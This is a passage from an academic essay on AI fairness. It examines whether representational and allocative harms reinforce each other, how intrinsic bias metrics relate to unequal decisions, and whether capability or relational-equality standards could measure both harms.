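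This is the clearest evidence of a loop that grows, but the loop runs only from representation to representation. No model in it was used to decide who got a job, and no change in hiring altered the next round of text. A stereotype can therefore strengthen along a chain of models even when allocation plays no part. How fast that happens in commercial models depends on how much of their training text comes from people and how well developers filter out the rest.

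### Reinforcement without runaway growth

"Mutually reinforcing" harms sound as if they must get steadily worse, but that doesn't follow. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Let A be the size of the allocation gap between two groups and R the size of the representation gap. In each period, half of each gap persists, and each gap also adds k times its size to the other:

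A<sub>next</sub> = 0.5A + kR

R<sub>next</sub> = 0.5R + kA

In this example, both gaps start at 1. If there is no link between them (k = 0), both fall to 0.5 in the next period. If k = 0.3, both fall to 0.8, then to 0.64, and eventually to almost nothing. The harms reinforce each other, since each gap is larger than it would have been alone, but both gaps still shrink. If k = 0.6, both gaps grow to 1.1, then to 1.21, and continue to grow. The dividing line is k = 0.5, where both gaps stay at 1.

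The two links can differ in strength. With these rates of persistence, the gaps grow in the long run only if the product of the two links exceeds 0.25. If the link from representation to allocation were 0.6 but the link back were only 0.1, the product would be 0.06 and the gaps would not keep growing. Good evidence for a strong effect in one direction therefore can't show whether the loop grows.

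Reinforcement makes the gaps larger even when they don't grow without limit. Suppose that discrimination from outside the loop adds 0.2 to each gap in every period. The gaps settle at 0.4 without a link, but with k = 0.3 they settle at 1, two and a half times as large, and stay there as long as the discrimination continues.

The example also shows that repairing one gap once doesn't keep it closed. With k = 0.3 and no outside discrimination, suppose a developer removes the representation gap once and leaves the allocation gap at 1. In the next period, the representation gap returns to 0.3, but the allocation gap falls to 0.5 instead of the 0.8 it would have reached without the repair. If k = 0.6, the same repair only delays their growth, and both gaps are larger than 1 by the eighth period. If a developer can do only one, permanently weakening a link is better than erasing a gap once.

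### Which links have been observed

Researchers have direct evidence for several parts of the loop, but it comes from different people, systems and countries.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal pay or roles create beliefs about a group | Experiments by Ridgeway and by Koenig and Eagly | Observed for invented groups |
| Beliefs about a group reduce its investment in skills | Coate and Loury's model | Inferred for real labour markets |
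| Unequal positions shape search results | Comparisons by Vlasceanu and Amodio and Rohrbach and colleagues | Observed as a correlation |
| Search results change beliefs and choices | Experiments in the same two studies | Observed, but only for hypothetical hiring |
| A model's output makes later models more biased | Retraining in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* | Observed in controlled tests |
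| Changed hiring alters the data for the next model | None of these studies | Inferred |

Unequal allocation plausibly shapes representation, since a firm that hires fewer women will have fewer women in its records and photographs. But one firm's hiring could have only a tiny effect on a model that learns from the whole internet. The effect should be larger where a company trains a model on its own past decisions, as with hiring software that looks for people like the firm's best employees.

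Combining the studies doesn't give a value for k either, because a change in guesses about wigmakers and a change in the share of women in pictures of parliament aren't on a common scale, and neither study measured how long its effect lasted. To estimate the links, researchers would have to follow one group's jobs and one system's depictions of that group through several rounds of hiring and retraining. Until they do, it is reasonable to expect the two harms to prolong each other in some settings, but too early to say that they grow with each round.

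## Does measured bias of one kind predict the other?

Researchers can also look for a link between the two harms by comparing many models at one point in time. If the harms reinforce each other, one might expect the models with the strongest stereotypes to make the most unequal decisions.

Much research on language software has relied on this expectation without testing it. The survey by Blodgett and colleagues found that papers often gave allocative harm as a motive but seldom measured it. Papers on word embeddings, the most common subject, were especially likely to be motivated by imagined effects on other systems. Only four papers in the survey tried to measure or reduce allocative harm. According to *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024), these four studied gender bias in software that guesses people's occupations rather than in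 decisions about who gets a job.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic metrics

An *intrinsic* bias metric measures associations inside a model, while an *extrinsic* one measures unequal results in a task the model performs. The usual intrinsic metric for embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It relies on the cosine between two words' lists of numbers, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for words with similar uses. For each word w, WEAT computes

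s(w) = average cosine with male words − average cosine with female words.

It then compares words about careers with words about family. Suppose that "salary" has an average cosine of 0.5 with male words and 0.3 with female words, so its s is 0.2. If "wedding" has averages of 0.2 and 0.5, its s is −0.3. The difference of 0.5 means that the embedding associates men with careers and women with family. A published score makes this comparison for whole lists of words and adjusts for how much their s values vary.

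One extrinsic metric uses coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a program that associates farmers with men may choose the nurse. If it finds the right person 90% of the time when the pronoun fits the stereotype and 75% of the time when it doesn't, its extrinsic bias is 15 percentage points.

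Extrinsic bias is not the same as allocative harm. When a system misreads a pronoun, for example, the harm is closer to poor service than to the loss of a job. Many of the studies that compare intrinsic and extrinsic metrics therefore test only part of the expectation that representational bias predicts allocative harm.

### Hundreds of embeddings

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether less biased embeddings produce less biased applications. They knew of no earlier research confirming this. They trained hundreds of models for two tasks, coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. To vary the bias, they made ordinary embeddings either less or more stereotyped. One method removed sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text, and another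 moved word vectors closer together or further apart after training. After each change, they measured the embeddings' bias again with WEAT and tested the application that used them.

The correlation between WEAT scores and unequal performance was not consistent across tasks and languages. In English coreference, it was moderate and positive for word2vec embeddings but not significant for fastText. In English hate speech detection, one measure of unequal performance rose with WEAT when the researchers moved the word vectors, but fell when they changed the embeddings' training text. For gender bias in Spanish, there was no positive correlation under any condition.

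The problem was partly that the metrics measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with an intrinsic test built from the words in the extrinsic one. Correlations were now moderate to high for coreference, but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could leave a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

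The choice of data can also create or remove a correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic metric that had correlated strongly with extrinsic ones when both were computed on the same data set. When the intrinsic metric was computed on different data, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models on predicting occupations from biographies. Some intrinsic metrics correlated strongly with unequal performance, but CrowS-Pairs, a widely used stereotype test, correlated less strongly. Five models is a small sample, but the result fits the others in that whether a researcher finds a link can depend on which stereotype test they choose.

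### When later training outweighs the stereotype

Developers usually pre-train a language model on a huge amount of general text and may then fine-tune it, training it further on examples of one task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether stereotypes from pre-training persist after fine-tuning. They tested many altered versions of one model, RoBERTa, on two tasks. One was inferring people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and the other was flagging toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

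In the ordinary model, stereotypes predicted unequal results, with a correlation of 0.43 across 28 occupations and 0.59 across 50 terms for social groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim". But most of this correlation arose because the general text and the task data contained similar cultural patterns. For occupations, a 10% rise in the share of biographies about women was associated with a 6.5% rise in the model's accuracy on women relative to men. Reducing the stereotype by as much as the researchers did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

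Interventions on the occupation task led to the same conclusion. Steed and colleagues reduced RoBERTa's stereotypes before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography was about a man. A model trained only on the task data, with no pre-training, showed almost the same pattern of inequality across occupations as a pre-trained one, with a correlation of 0.93.

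Pre-training mattered more for classifying toxic comments. The fine-tuned model flagged the single word "gay" as toxic. Deleting from the task data every comment that mentioned a group didn't remove the model's bias, though it did for a model without pre-training. An association learned from general text can therefore survive fine-tuning and get harmless comments taken down.

A more recent experiment supports the link between stereotypes and decisions. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) asked three language models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They trained the models to give both answers similar probabilities, with a penalty for changing their responses to neutral prompts. They then tested the models' predictions on standard credit,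 employment and income data sets. In most settings, weaker stereotypes went with fairer predictions, and accuracy did not fall significantly.

The two studies may disagree because they weakened stereotypes differently. Steed and colleagues subtracted the directions that tracked gender from RoBERTa's embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had avoided such methods because these leave each word with the same neighbours, so the bias may only look smaller. Arzaghi and colleagues instead retrained the models on questions about money that resemble the later tasks. Their success might not extend to stereotypes less closely related to the decision, and the retraining could have changed more than the stereotypes.

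### Equal averages, unequal selection

Many studies of bias in decisions compare the average scores or error rates of different groups. But an employer with three vacancies has to rank the applicants, and only those at the top get anything. Cyberey and colleagues argue that the usual metrics overlook this step from prediction to decision. An invented example shows how:

| Group | Applicants' scores | Average |
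|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 79, 78, 23 | 65 |
| B | 70, 68, 62, 60 | 65 |

The three best scores all belong to group A, so the employer hires 75% of group A's applicants and none of group B's. An auditor who compares average scores still finds no bias, because the score of 23 lowers group A's average without affecting who gets the jobs.

Cyberey and colleagues propose an index that uses the order of the applicants, the *rank-biserial correlation*. It takes every possible pair of one applicant from each group and computes

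RB = f − u,

where f is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the member of group A higher, and u is the share in which it ranks the member of group B higher. The example has 16 pairs. Group A's top three each beat all four members of group B, which makes 12 wins, and its last member loses four times. RB is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to rank higher, and 1 means that every member of group A ranks above every member of group B.

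The researchers compared this index with three older metrics across ten language models and two tasks. For résumé screening, they used real listings for four jobs and had GPT-3.5 write six résumés for each. They gave the applicants names typical of men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. They asked each model whether an applicant suited the job and used its probability of answering yes as the score. For essay grading, the models rated English essays by native speakers and by students from ten Asian countries and territories. The researchers then simulated many rounds in which only the highest-scoring candidates were selected.

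The older metrics included the gap in average scores and two that compare the full distributions of scores, earth mover's distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence. The table gives each metric's correlation with the gap in selection rates between groups, first among all candidates and then among qualified ones.

| Metric | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
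| Gap in average scores | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The gap in average scores was almost useless as a predictor for résumés, and offering up to five places instead of one hardly helped. The gap was a much better predictor for essays, probably because essay scores were spread more evenly, while résumé scores were lopsided and had more extreme values. An auditor choosing a résumé screener by the older metrics would often have rated a more biased model as fairer. The older metrics also all understated the disadvantage to white women, but the new index did not.

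The index has an advantage in this comparison because both it and the selections depend on the order of the scores. It can still fail, since it counts the whole ranking and not just the top. For example, if group A scores 90, 80, 40 and 40, and group B scores 70, 65, 60 and 55, the averages are equal and each group wins eight of the 16 pairs, so RB is 0. But if there are two places, group A takes both. An auditor who knows how many places there are would do better to simulate the selection directly.

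None of the four metrics measures stereotypes, so these results provide no direct evidence on whether stereotypes cause unequal allocation. They do suggest that studies looking for such an effect in average scores could miss it, because a stereotype could change who ranks highest without changing the averages.

### Bedtime stories and other realistic uses

Stereotype tests don't even reliably predict stereotypes in ordinary use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared a standard test with three tasks people might actually give a model. The standard test compares how likely the model is to continue an unfinished sentence, such as "accountant is", with male or female words. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a profile of an imaginary user for product designers, and a short exercise for people learning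 English. They used the same 40 occupations throughout and counted how often the person in the longer texts was a man or a woman.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues scored nine models in three ways: how far each was from an even split between men and women, how far it favoured men overall, and how closely it followed occupational stereotypes. Scores on the standard tests had no significant correlation with scores on the realistic ones. Using the standard tests to pick the least biased model would have worked no better than chance. In an earlier draft with seven models (2024), they reported that the middle-sized of three Llama 2 models was the least biased on every standard measure, but in only two of nine realistic comparisons.

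The realistic tasks mostly didn't predict one another either, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write stereotyped exercises. The short tests and the realistic tasks both concern how a model depicts people. If a short test can't predict the depictions in a story, there is little reason to expect it to predict who gets a loan.

### Chilean surnames

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared stereotypes and decisions in eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the stereotype test, each model received only a person's surname and divided 100 points among possible backgrounds for that person. All eight gave prestigious schools and universities more points for surnames that Chileans associate with the upper class than for common ones. The differences ranged from 6 to 62 points, and the smallest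 was not statistically significant. Rare surnames without elite associations didn't have the same effect, so the models weren't just reacting to unusual names.

The models then scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, each shown with different surnames but identical evidence. In five models, the average effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit set in advance for a negligible effect. Results for the other three were borderline or imprecise. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest stereotype, at 62 points, but its scores for elite and common names differed by only a hundredth of a point.

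The correlation between stereotype and decision was 0.20 across the eight models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair. Neither was statistically significant. Eight models give a very imprecise estimate, as the study acknowledges. The decisions also showed little inequality for a stereotype to predict. The profiles contained clear evidence on four relevant criteria, and a stereotype might matter more when a decision-maker knows less about the applicant. The study also compared average scores, which can hide differences in who would win a limited place. Even so, Gemini's result shows that a model can express a strong stereotype when asked for one and barely use it when scoring applicants.

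### A poor proxy can still be a cause

These results are a good reason not to treat a stereotype score as a proxy for fair allocation. A bank that chooses the model with the best stereotype score can't infer that the model will lend fairly, so it has to test the model's lending decisions. But a weak correlation doesn't show that stereotypes have no effect on allocation.

One reason is that the stereotype scores may be inaccurate, and researchers dispute whether representational harm can be validly measured. In a test of stereotypes in Nepali culture, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's agreement with a stereotype poorly predicted whether it completed sentences in line with that stereotype. If two measures of the same stereotype disagree, they can't both be accurate, and random error in a measure weakens its correlation even with outcomes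 that the stereotype does affect. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that findings conflict on whether bias carries over into tasks because some studies used one kind of metric inside the model and another for its output.

A stereotype can also affect allocation by influencing the people who see it. In experiments by Vlasceanu and Amodio, the pictures participants saw in search results changed which applicants they chose. A test of the search engine's own decisions would miss this effect, because the search engine doesn't choose applicants.

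Later training can hide an effect too. Suppose stereotypes create a hiring gap of 2 percentage points in one model and 10 in another, and the second model's developer then uses further training to lower the gap by 8. Both models now have a gap of 2 points, so the strength of the stereotype no longer predicts the gap. Yet the stereotype still affects the second model's decisions, because without it, the same training would produce an 8-point gap in the other direction. A strong correlation would be just as hard to interpret, as the RoBERTa example showed, because the same patterns in the data may produce both stereotypes and unequal decisions.

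Experiments could provide better evidence against the link. Researchers would take a model that selects groups unequally for a limited number of places, weaken one stereotype in it without changing the task data, and use several tests to check that the stereotype had also weakened in ordinary use. If the selection gap stayed almost the same, within a margin set in advance, across many models and tasks, stereotypes inside models would probably not be an important cause of their unequal decisions. The result for RoBERTa and biographies is a limited example of such a finding, while the results of Arzaghi and colleagues are evidence for the link.

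That experiment would not test how the depictions affect people. To test this, researchers could randomly assign recruiters to see either a model's usual descriptions and pictures of a group or less stereotyped ones, then record whom they hired. If a large trial found almost no difference in real hiring, that would count against Crawford's claim that depictions lead employers to withhold jobs.

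## Could a measure of what people are able to do cover both harms?

Stereotype scores and selection rates each measure one of the two harms, and a good result on one guarantees little about the other. Lundgard proposes judging systems by what people are able to do, which both harms can reduce. The idea comes from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in a 1979 lecture as an alternative to judging justice by the resources people have.

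### From resources to capabilities

A train ticket gets most people to work, but it is useless to a wheelchair user if the station has no ramp. The ticket is a *resource*, and the ramp and the traveller's body are *conversion factors*, the circumstances that determine what someone can do with a resource. Getting to work is a *functioning*, something a person does or is. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, so someone who could take the train but prefers to cycle still has the capability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, the freedom to achieve well-being matters most, and that freedom consists of capabilities.

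Sen was arguing mainly against Rawls, whose primary goods include rights and opportunities as well as income. Kelleher (2013) reconstructs the argument in *Capabilities versus Resources*. A resource measure treats two people with the same resources as equally well off, even if one can't walk and has to spend part of her income on getting around. Sen said that judging advantage this way leads to "a partially blind morality".

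Capability theorists disagree about which capabilities matter. Sen leaves the choice to public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, practical reason (being able to plan one's own life) and affiliation (being able to live with others), and wants everyone to have at least a minimum of each. Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, makes the narrower claim that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens in a democracy.

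Institutions can change what people are able to do only indirectly, by supplying resources or changing people's surroundings. Lundgard therefore keeps redistribution but judges its success by what people are then able to do. A job platform would still send out skills tests and spend money on making them work with screen readers, but it would succeed only if blind applicants could actually compete for the jobs. Prejudice can prevent that just as a lack of money can, so Lundgard thinks one measure could cover both harms.

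### Sensitivity and publicity

Philosophers on both sides of the debate use two criteria for a measure of justice. *Sensitivity* means the measure reflects the differences in people's bodies and circumstances that affect their well-being. *Publicity* means other people can read and verify the measure. Without publicity, people can't prove their complaints, and nobody can hold the institution to account.

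Resource measures are easy for the public to check, because anyone with the figures can compare two incomes, or a model's accuracy for two groups, and say which is higher. But they don't measure whether people can use what they have. Capability measures capture more because they combine several values, sometimes including written testimony, but this makes comparisons less clear. They also require more personal information. For example, a platform can't tell whether blind applicants are finishing its test unless it knows who is blind, and many blind applicants have good reason not to tell an employer.

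Lundgard has two answers to the worry about publicity. One is to accept some loss of precision if a more exact measure would overlook injustice. The other is to let the people affected choose the measure through a democratic process. The second answer is weaker than it looks, because applicants could help choose a measure and still be unable to verify the scores the platform reports.

Lundgard also points out that capability measures are already in use, citing the United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped design. The 2002 version combined life expectancy, adult literacy, school enrolment and national income per person into one score. Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, objects that enrolment and income are resources. He adds that life expectancy is a national average, so a country where the poorer half can expect to live 30 years and the richer half 70 scores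 the same as one where everyone can expect 50. The index is easy to publish and compare partly because it ignores such differences, so it doesn't show that a measure can fully meet both criteria.

### Five steps for a hiring platform

Lundgard adapts a five-step procedure from Murphy and Gardoni (2012), in *Design, Risk and Capabilities*. On a hiring platform it would work as follows:

1. **Choose the capabilities with the people affected.** The platform consults its users, including people who use screen readers. Lundgard suggests that they might choose being able to complete the skills test and being able to talk to a human recruiter.
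2. **Choose an indicator for each capability.** For the test, this could be whether applicants submit it without reporting difficulties.
3. **Convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1.** If 30% of blind applicants submit the test without difficulty, their score could be 0.3. This step is optional, since some evidence, such as written testimony, may be more useful as it is.
4. **Combine the scores**, for example by averaging them.
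5. **Redesign the platform until everyone reaches a baseline.** Once they do, raise the baseline.

Lundgard has not tried this on a real platform, and the first two steps are harder than they sound. People who have never been able to reach a recruiter may not think to ask for one. A company can also consult disabled users for show and then ignore them. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cripping AI* that researchers should stop treating disabled people as "passive recipients of protection" and recognise their key role in making technology accessible. On that view, screen reader users should help with the redesign as well as with choosing what to measure.

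Indicators usually record what people did, which can differ from what they could have done. One applicant may abandon a test because she has found another job, and another may submit it only because a friend read the questions aloud. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, a guide to measuring poverty, suggests that a missing achievement can count as a missing capability if people value the achievement and would choose it. It is fairly safe to assume that people who have applied for a job want the job, but less safe to assume that they want to talk to a recruiter.

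### What an average hides

Suppose we add the ability to contest a rejection as a third capability, and blind applicants have these invented scores on two platforms.

| | Complete the test | Reach a recruiter | Contest a rejection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform A** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Platform B** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The averages are the same, but most blind applicants can't finish the test on platform A, and excellent customer support won't help them get the job. Only the baseline in the fifth step could distinguish the platforms. If it is 0.6 for every capability, A fails and B passes. But Lundgard doesn't say whether the baseline applies to each capability or to the combined score, and in the second case both platforms pass. A geometric mean penalises low scores more heavily, but it still gives A 0.62, which is above the baseline.

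The procedure therefore needs a separate baseline for each capability. Nussbaum's version of the approach supports this, since she holds that no single scale can measure them all. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which builds on her list, interprets her as allowing additions but not the removal of any central capability, because removing one would violate human dignity. If so, good scores on other capabilities can't make up for a test that people are unable to take.

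Averaging across people can hide a small group's low score, as it did with auto-complete, so a platform would also have to report blind and sighted applicants' scores separately.

Even separate averages for each capability can't show whether the same people are worst off on all of them. Pogge makes this criticism of the Human Development Index and suggests combining each person's results before comparing people. Alkire (2015), in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, presents a method that does this with two cut-offs. The first determines whether a person falls short on each capability, and the second determines how many shortfalls count as poverty. A hiring platform would have to set the second cut-off at one, because being unable to take the test is enough to exclude someone.

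Lundgard describes the aim as "equal capabilities", but a fixed baseline allows any amount of inequality above it. Raising the baseline whenever everyone reaches it brings people closer to equality, but the work may never end. *The acceptability and the tolerability of societal risks* suggests a more practical arrangement with two levels. People may fall below the higher level briefly if the loss is reversible, but nobody should ever fall below the lower one. A platform could then tolerate a screen reader fault if it repairs the fault within a day and extends the deadline, but not a test that blind people can never take.

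### The case for resources

Pogge, who defends resource measures, argues that a standard of justice has to specify exactly how much each person is owed. To meet this requirement with capabilities, people would have to agree on a list of them, how to measure each one, and how much weight each deserves. Nussbaum's list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction and the ability to feel justified anger, which not everyone would accept as matters of justice.

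Sen replies that rough agreement about weights is often enough. In the example, platform A is better if completing the test counts for less than a third of the total, and B is better if it counts for more. People who agree only that it should count for more than a third can therefore still rank the platforms. Pogge accepts that such partial rankings are possible but thinks they are too vague for designing institutions. This vagueness is a serious problem for a government setting the size of a disability payment. It matters less for a platform repairing its test, because the repair doesn't depend on calculating what each applicant is owed.

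Pogge also objects that the capability approach labels people as deficient. People differ in countless ways, and someone with poor eyesight may have a superb memory. A resource theorist can accept these differences without ranking people, but according to Pogge, a capability theorist has to declare some people worse endowed overall to justify giving them more. He imagines officials writing letters that begin "Dear Naturally Disfavored".

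According to a summary on the Diversity Reading List, Anderson replies that a capability measure is better at handling discrimination against disabled people. She argues that lacking some natural ability doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A capability also depends on the person's surroundings, so the fault may lie with the station or the test.

Pogge can agree that the surroundings are at fault. His own example is traffic lights without sound, which he says treat blind people worse, and he suggests free guide dogs as compensation. But the lights are the same for everyone, so we can only see that they treat blind people worse by asking what blind people can do with them, which is a question about capabilities.

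Whether anyone is labelled depends largely on the remedy. A blind applicant has to disclose her blindness if a platform offers extra time on request, but not if it makes its test accessible to everyone. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes a more intrusive option, a hiring algorithm that takes into account how applicants' social circumstances affected their chances of gaining qualifications. This could be fairer than comparing qualifications alone, but the algorithm would have to estimate how disadvantaged each applicant had been, so Pogge's objection would fully apply.

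Pogge argues that if justice requires raising the lowest level of capability, it requires spending more and more on the people with the greatest shortfalls for as long as this does them any good. This objection applies to Lundgard's rising baseline, but less to a fixed minimum. Even a fixed minimum can be demanding. Nussbaum (2014) writes that no nation fully meets the demands of her list of capabilities, which she compares to those of a well-written constitution.

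Kelleher thinks the two sides disagree less about what matters in a person's life than about which duties are duties of justice. Pogge accepts that a disabled person with an ordinary share of resources may be worse off than others. He says society may have a strong duty of humanity or solidarity to help her, but that she can't demand help as a right. Kelleher agrees that capability theorists must show that their demands on other people are reasonable, but concludes that some capabilities matter to justice.

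The hiring test is an easier case than most because the platform created the obstacle. Pogge also regards the exclusion of disabled people from employment as unjust, so both sides can condemn the test. He accepts capabilities as a check on resource measures. If many people above the poverty line are malnourished, he says, something may be wrong with the line. The same check would reveal the problem with a platform counting only the tests it sends.

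### Capabilities in recent AI research

Researchers have begun to test AI systems in this way. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from imaginary people with rights they can't use in practice. One is a doctoral student in the United States who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. She doesn't mention the ban, so a model that fails to infer it may suggest an emergency visa she can't get. The researchers scored 15 language models from 1 to 5 on whether they understood the person's situation and whether the person could act on their advice.

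Every model scored lower on advice than on understanding, by 24% on average. The gap was only 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the best scores on both, 4.17 for advice and 4.41 for understanding. Safety was a bigger problem, and no model averaged above 3.1. The advice often depended on the police or the courts protecting the person asking. For example, when a woman in a Middle Eastern country was under pressure to marry her rapist, models suggested calling local law enforcement.

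Advice like this is a poor service, and it also treats people whom the police protect as the norm. Testing whether advice is usable can therefore detect a failure that involves both harms. But the test doesn't compare these people with others who face fewer constraints, so it can't measure how unequally the models serve the two groups. The gap between the two scores is also hard to interpret, because a 4 for understanding may not represent the same quality as a 4 for advice. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the 15 models, gave the scores, although it agreed closely with people from the regions concerned on a sample of answers.

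In *CARE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead studied real users, watching 12 people look up a question about contraception or pregnancy with Google Search, ChatGPT and Layla's Got You, a simpler chatbot that gives fixed answers. The same feature often helped some people and hindered others. Google's list of separate sources gave several participants more control over what to believe, but one found the amount of information unmanageable. A non-binary participant used the list to find organisations that openly supported people like them. An average rating of each tool would have hidden these differences.

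The study was small, and most participants were highly educated. It also covered only part of Lundgard's procedure. The researchers took eight capabilities from Nussbaum's list instead of asking participants to choose them, and they reported themes from the interviews without combining scores or setting a baseline. So neither study shows whether the whole procedure would work.

### Is equal standing a capability?

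A list of capabilities can include standing. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, define affiliation as "socially included and respected" whatever one's gender, age or identity. But whether a list covers standing depends on who writes it and how they word it. The restaurant that sends wheelchair users through the service entrance still gives them the capability to eat there. It fails the measure only if the capability is defined as eating there on the same terms as other customers, and that definition already contains the standard of equal treatment that the measure was supposed to supply.

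Even a measure of whether people can appear in public without shame can miss representational harm. Anderson considers people who can't do this because others find them ugly. She thinks a liberal society can't completely stop the stigma, so it may be better to offer them plastic surgery. Pogge uses this example to attack her for labelling people, but it also shows a problem with the measure. After the surgery, these people can go out without shame, so the measure records an improvement, even though contempt for ugliness is as strong as before. The offer of surgery may even seem to confirm that contempt.

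The measure would also work poorly for the arrest advertisements, which can lower the standing of Black Americans who never see them. One could call this a loss of affiliation for the whole group, but it would be very hard to find in any one person's score, and a platform that consulted only its own users would not look for it. The measure works best for harms like the inaccessible test, where low standing takes the form of an obstacle to a particular person. For demeaning depictions, researchers would still need separate evidence about how people regard and treat the group.

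## Could a standard of equal standing cover both harms?

A capability measure works least well for harms to a whole group's reputation. Two recent proposals start from that problem and focus on how members of different groups stand in relation to one another. The philosopher Youjin Kong combines this relational idea of equality with the distributive one. Severin Engelmann and Daniel Susser apply Fraser's participatory parity to generative AI.

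### Why equal shares don't explain stereotypes

Kong's *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (2025) responds to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, which bases fairness on equality of opportunity. The textbook describes three versions of equality of opportunity, and Kong matches them with fairness metrics.

| Version | What it requires | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Similarly qualified people have similar chances | Calibration: a score means the same for every group |
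| Middle | Decision-makers discount differences that injustice has caused | Equal error rates |
| Broad | People of equal ability and ambition can realise their potential equally well | Demographic parity |

These metrics can give conflicting results. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. They found that among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high risk about twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high score was equally likely to be right for either race. Kong observes that both sides were arguing about shares, since ProPublica compared how the burden of mistakes fell on each race and the developer compared how reliable the scores were for each.

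Stereotypes don't fit this pattern. Kong's research team asked language models from large South Korean companies for stories about a murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian, and the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. The research was exploratory, and Kong gives no figures. A distributive theorist could treat bad portrayals as a burden to be shared equally, with the Canadian as the culprit in half the stories. Kong repeats Young's objection that respect is a relation and can't be divided. Kong also objects that the reason respect should be equal is that people are moral equals. This is the relational principle, so the distributive account depends on the view it was supposed to replace.

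This argument may prove more than Kong wants, because people's equal moral worth is also a natural reason to give them equal opportunities. The relational principle could therefore be the basis of both kinds of equality. Equal shares would also be a reasonable remedy in some cases. If the culprit were Canadian as often as Pakistani, the stories would no longer link murder with Pakistanis in particular. But a photo program that labelled equal numbers of Black and white people as gorillas would still demean Black people.

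### Esteem, standing and domination

For Kong, representational harms are wrong because they support social hierarchies. Anderson, whose theory Kong adopts, defines these as lasting inequalities between groups that laws, norms and habits keep in place. She distinguishes three kinds:

- **Esteem:** widely accepted stereotypes make some groups objects of contempt and others objects of honour.
- **Standing:** institutions give more weight to some groups' interests than to others'.
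- **Domination:** some groups are subject to the arbitrary and unaccountable power of others.

In *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Anderson applies this to racially segregated schools in the United States. She argues that equal funding would not have made the schools equal, because the point of separating Black children was to stigmatise them.

Kong classifies stereotyping and demeaning as attacks on esteem, and erasing and reifying as failures of standing. For example, some airport body scanners require staff to select "male" or "female" for each traveller. A non-binary person may set off an alarm under either setting and have to be searched, because the designers overlooked travellers who fit neither category. Kong treats domination as part of the wider structure behind both types of harm, as when people cannot contest the automated decisions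 that affect them.

Standing connects the two types of harm. In Kong's analysis it has two parts: an institution gives less weight to a group's interests, which treats people as inferiors, and the group therefore gets less, which is an unequal allocation.

Kong takes an example from the textbook. A study of Uber drivers attributed the gap between men's and women's earnings to experience, speed and location, and concluded that neither the algorithm nor the customers were discriminating. According to the textbook's reply, harassment drives some women to quit before they gain experience, people judge women more harshly for driving fast, and some well-paid routes are less safe for them. A pay formula that rewards speed and location doesn't adjust for these problems, so women earn less under a rule that is the same for everyone. This explanation is plausible, but the reply includes no estimate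 of how much of the gap it accounts for.

The three hierarchies usually favour the same groups, but Anderson notes that someone can rank high in one and low in another. Under old marriage laws, a woman who married into wealth enjoyed more esteem than a worker but was powerless against her husband. Similarly, a model might describe women in flattering terms and still work badly for them, so a test for insults would not detect their low standing.

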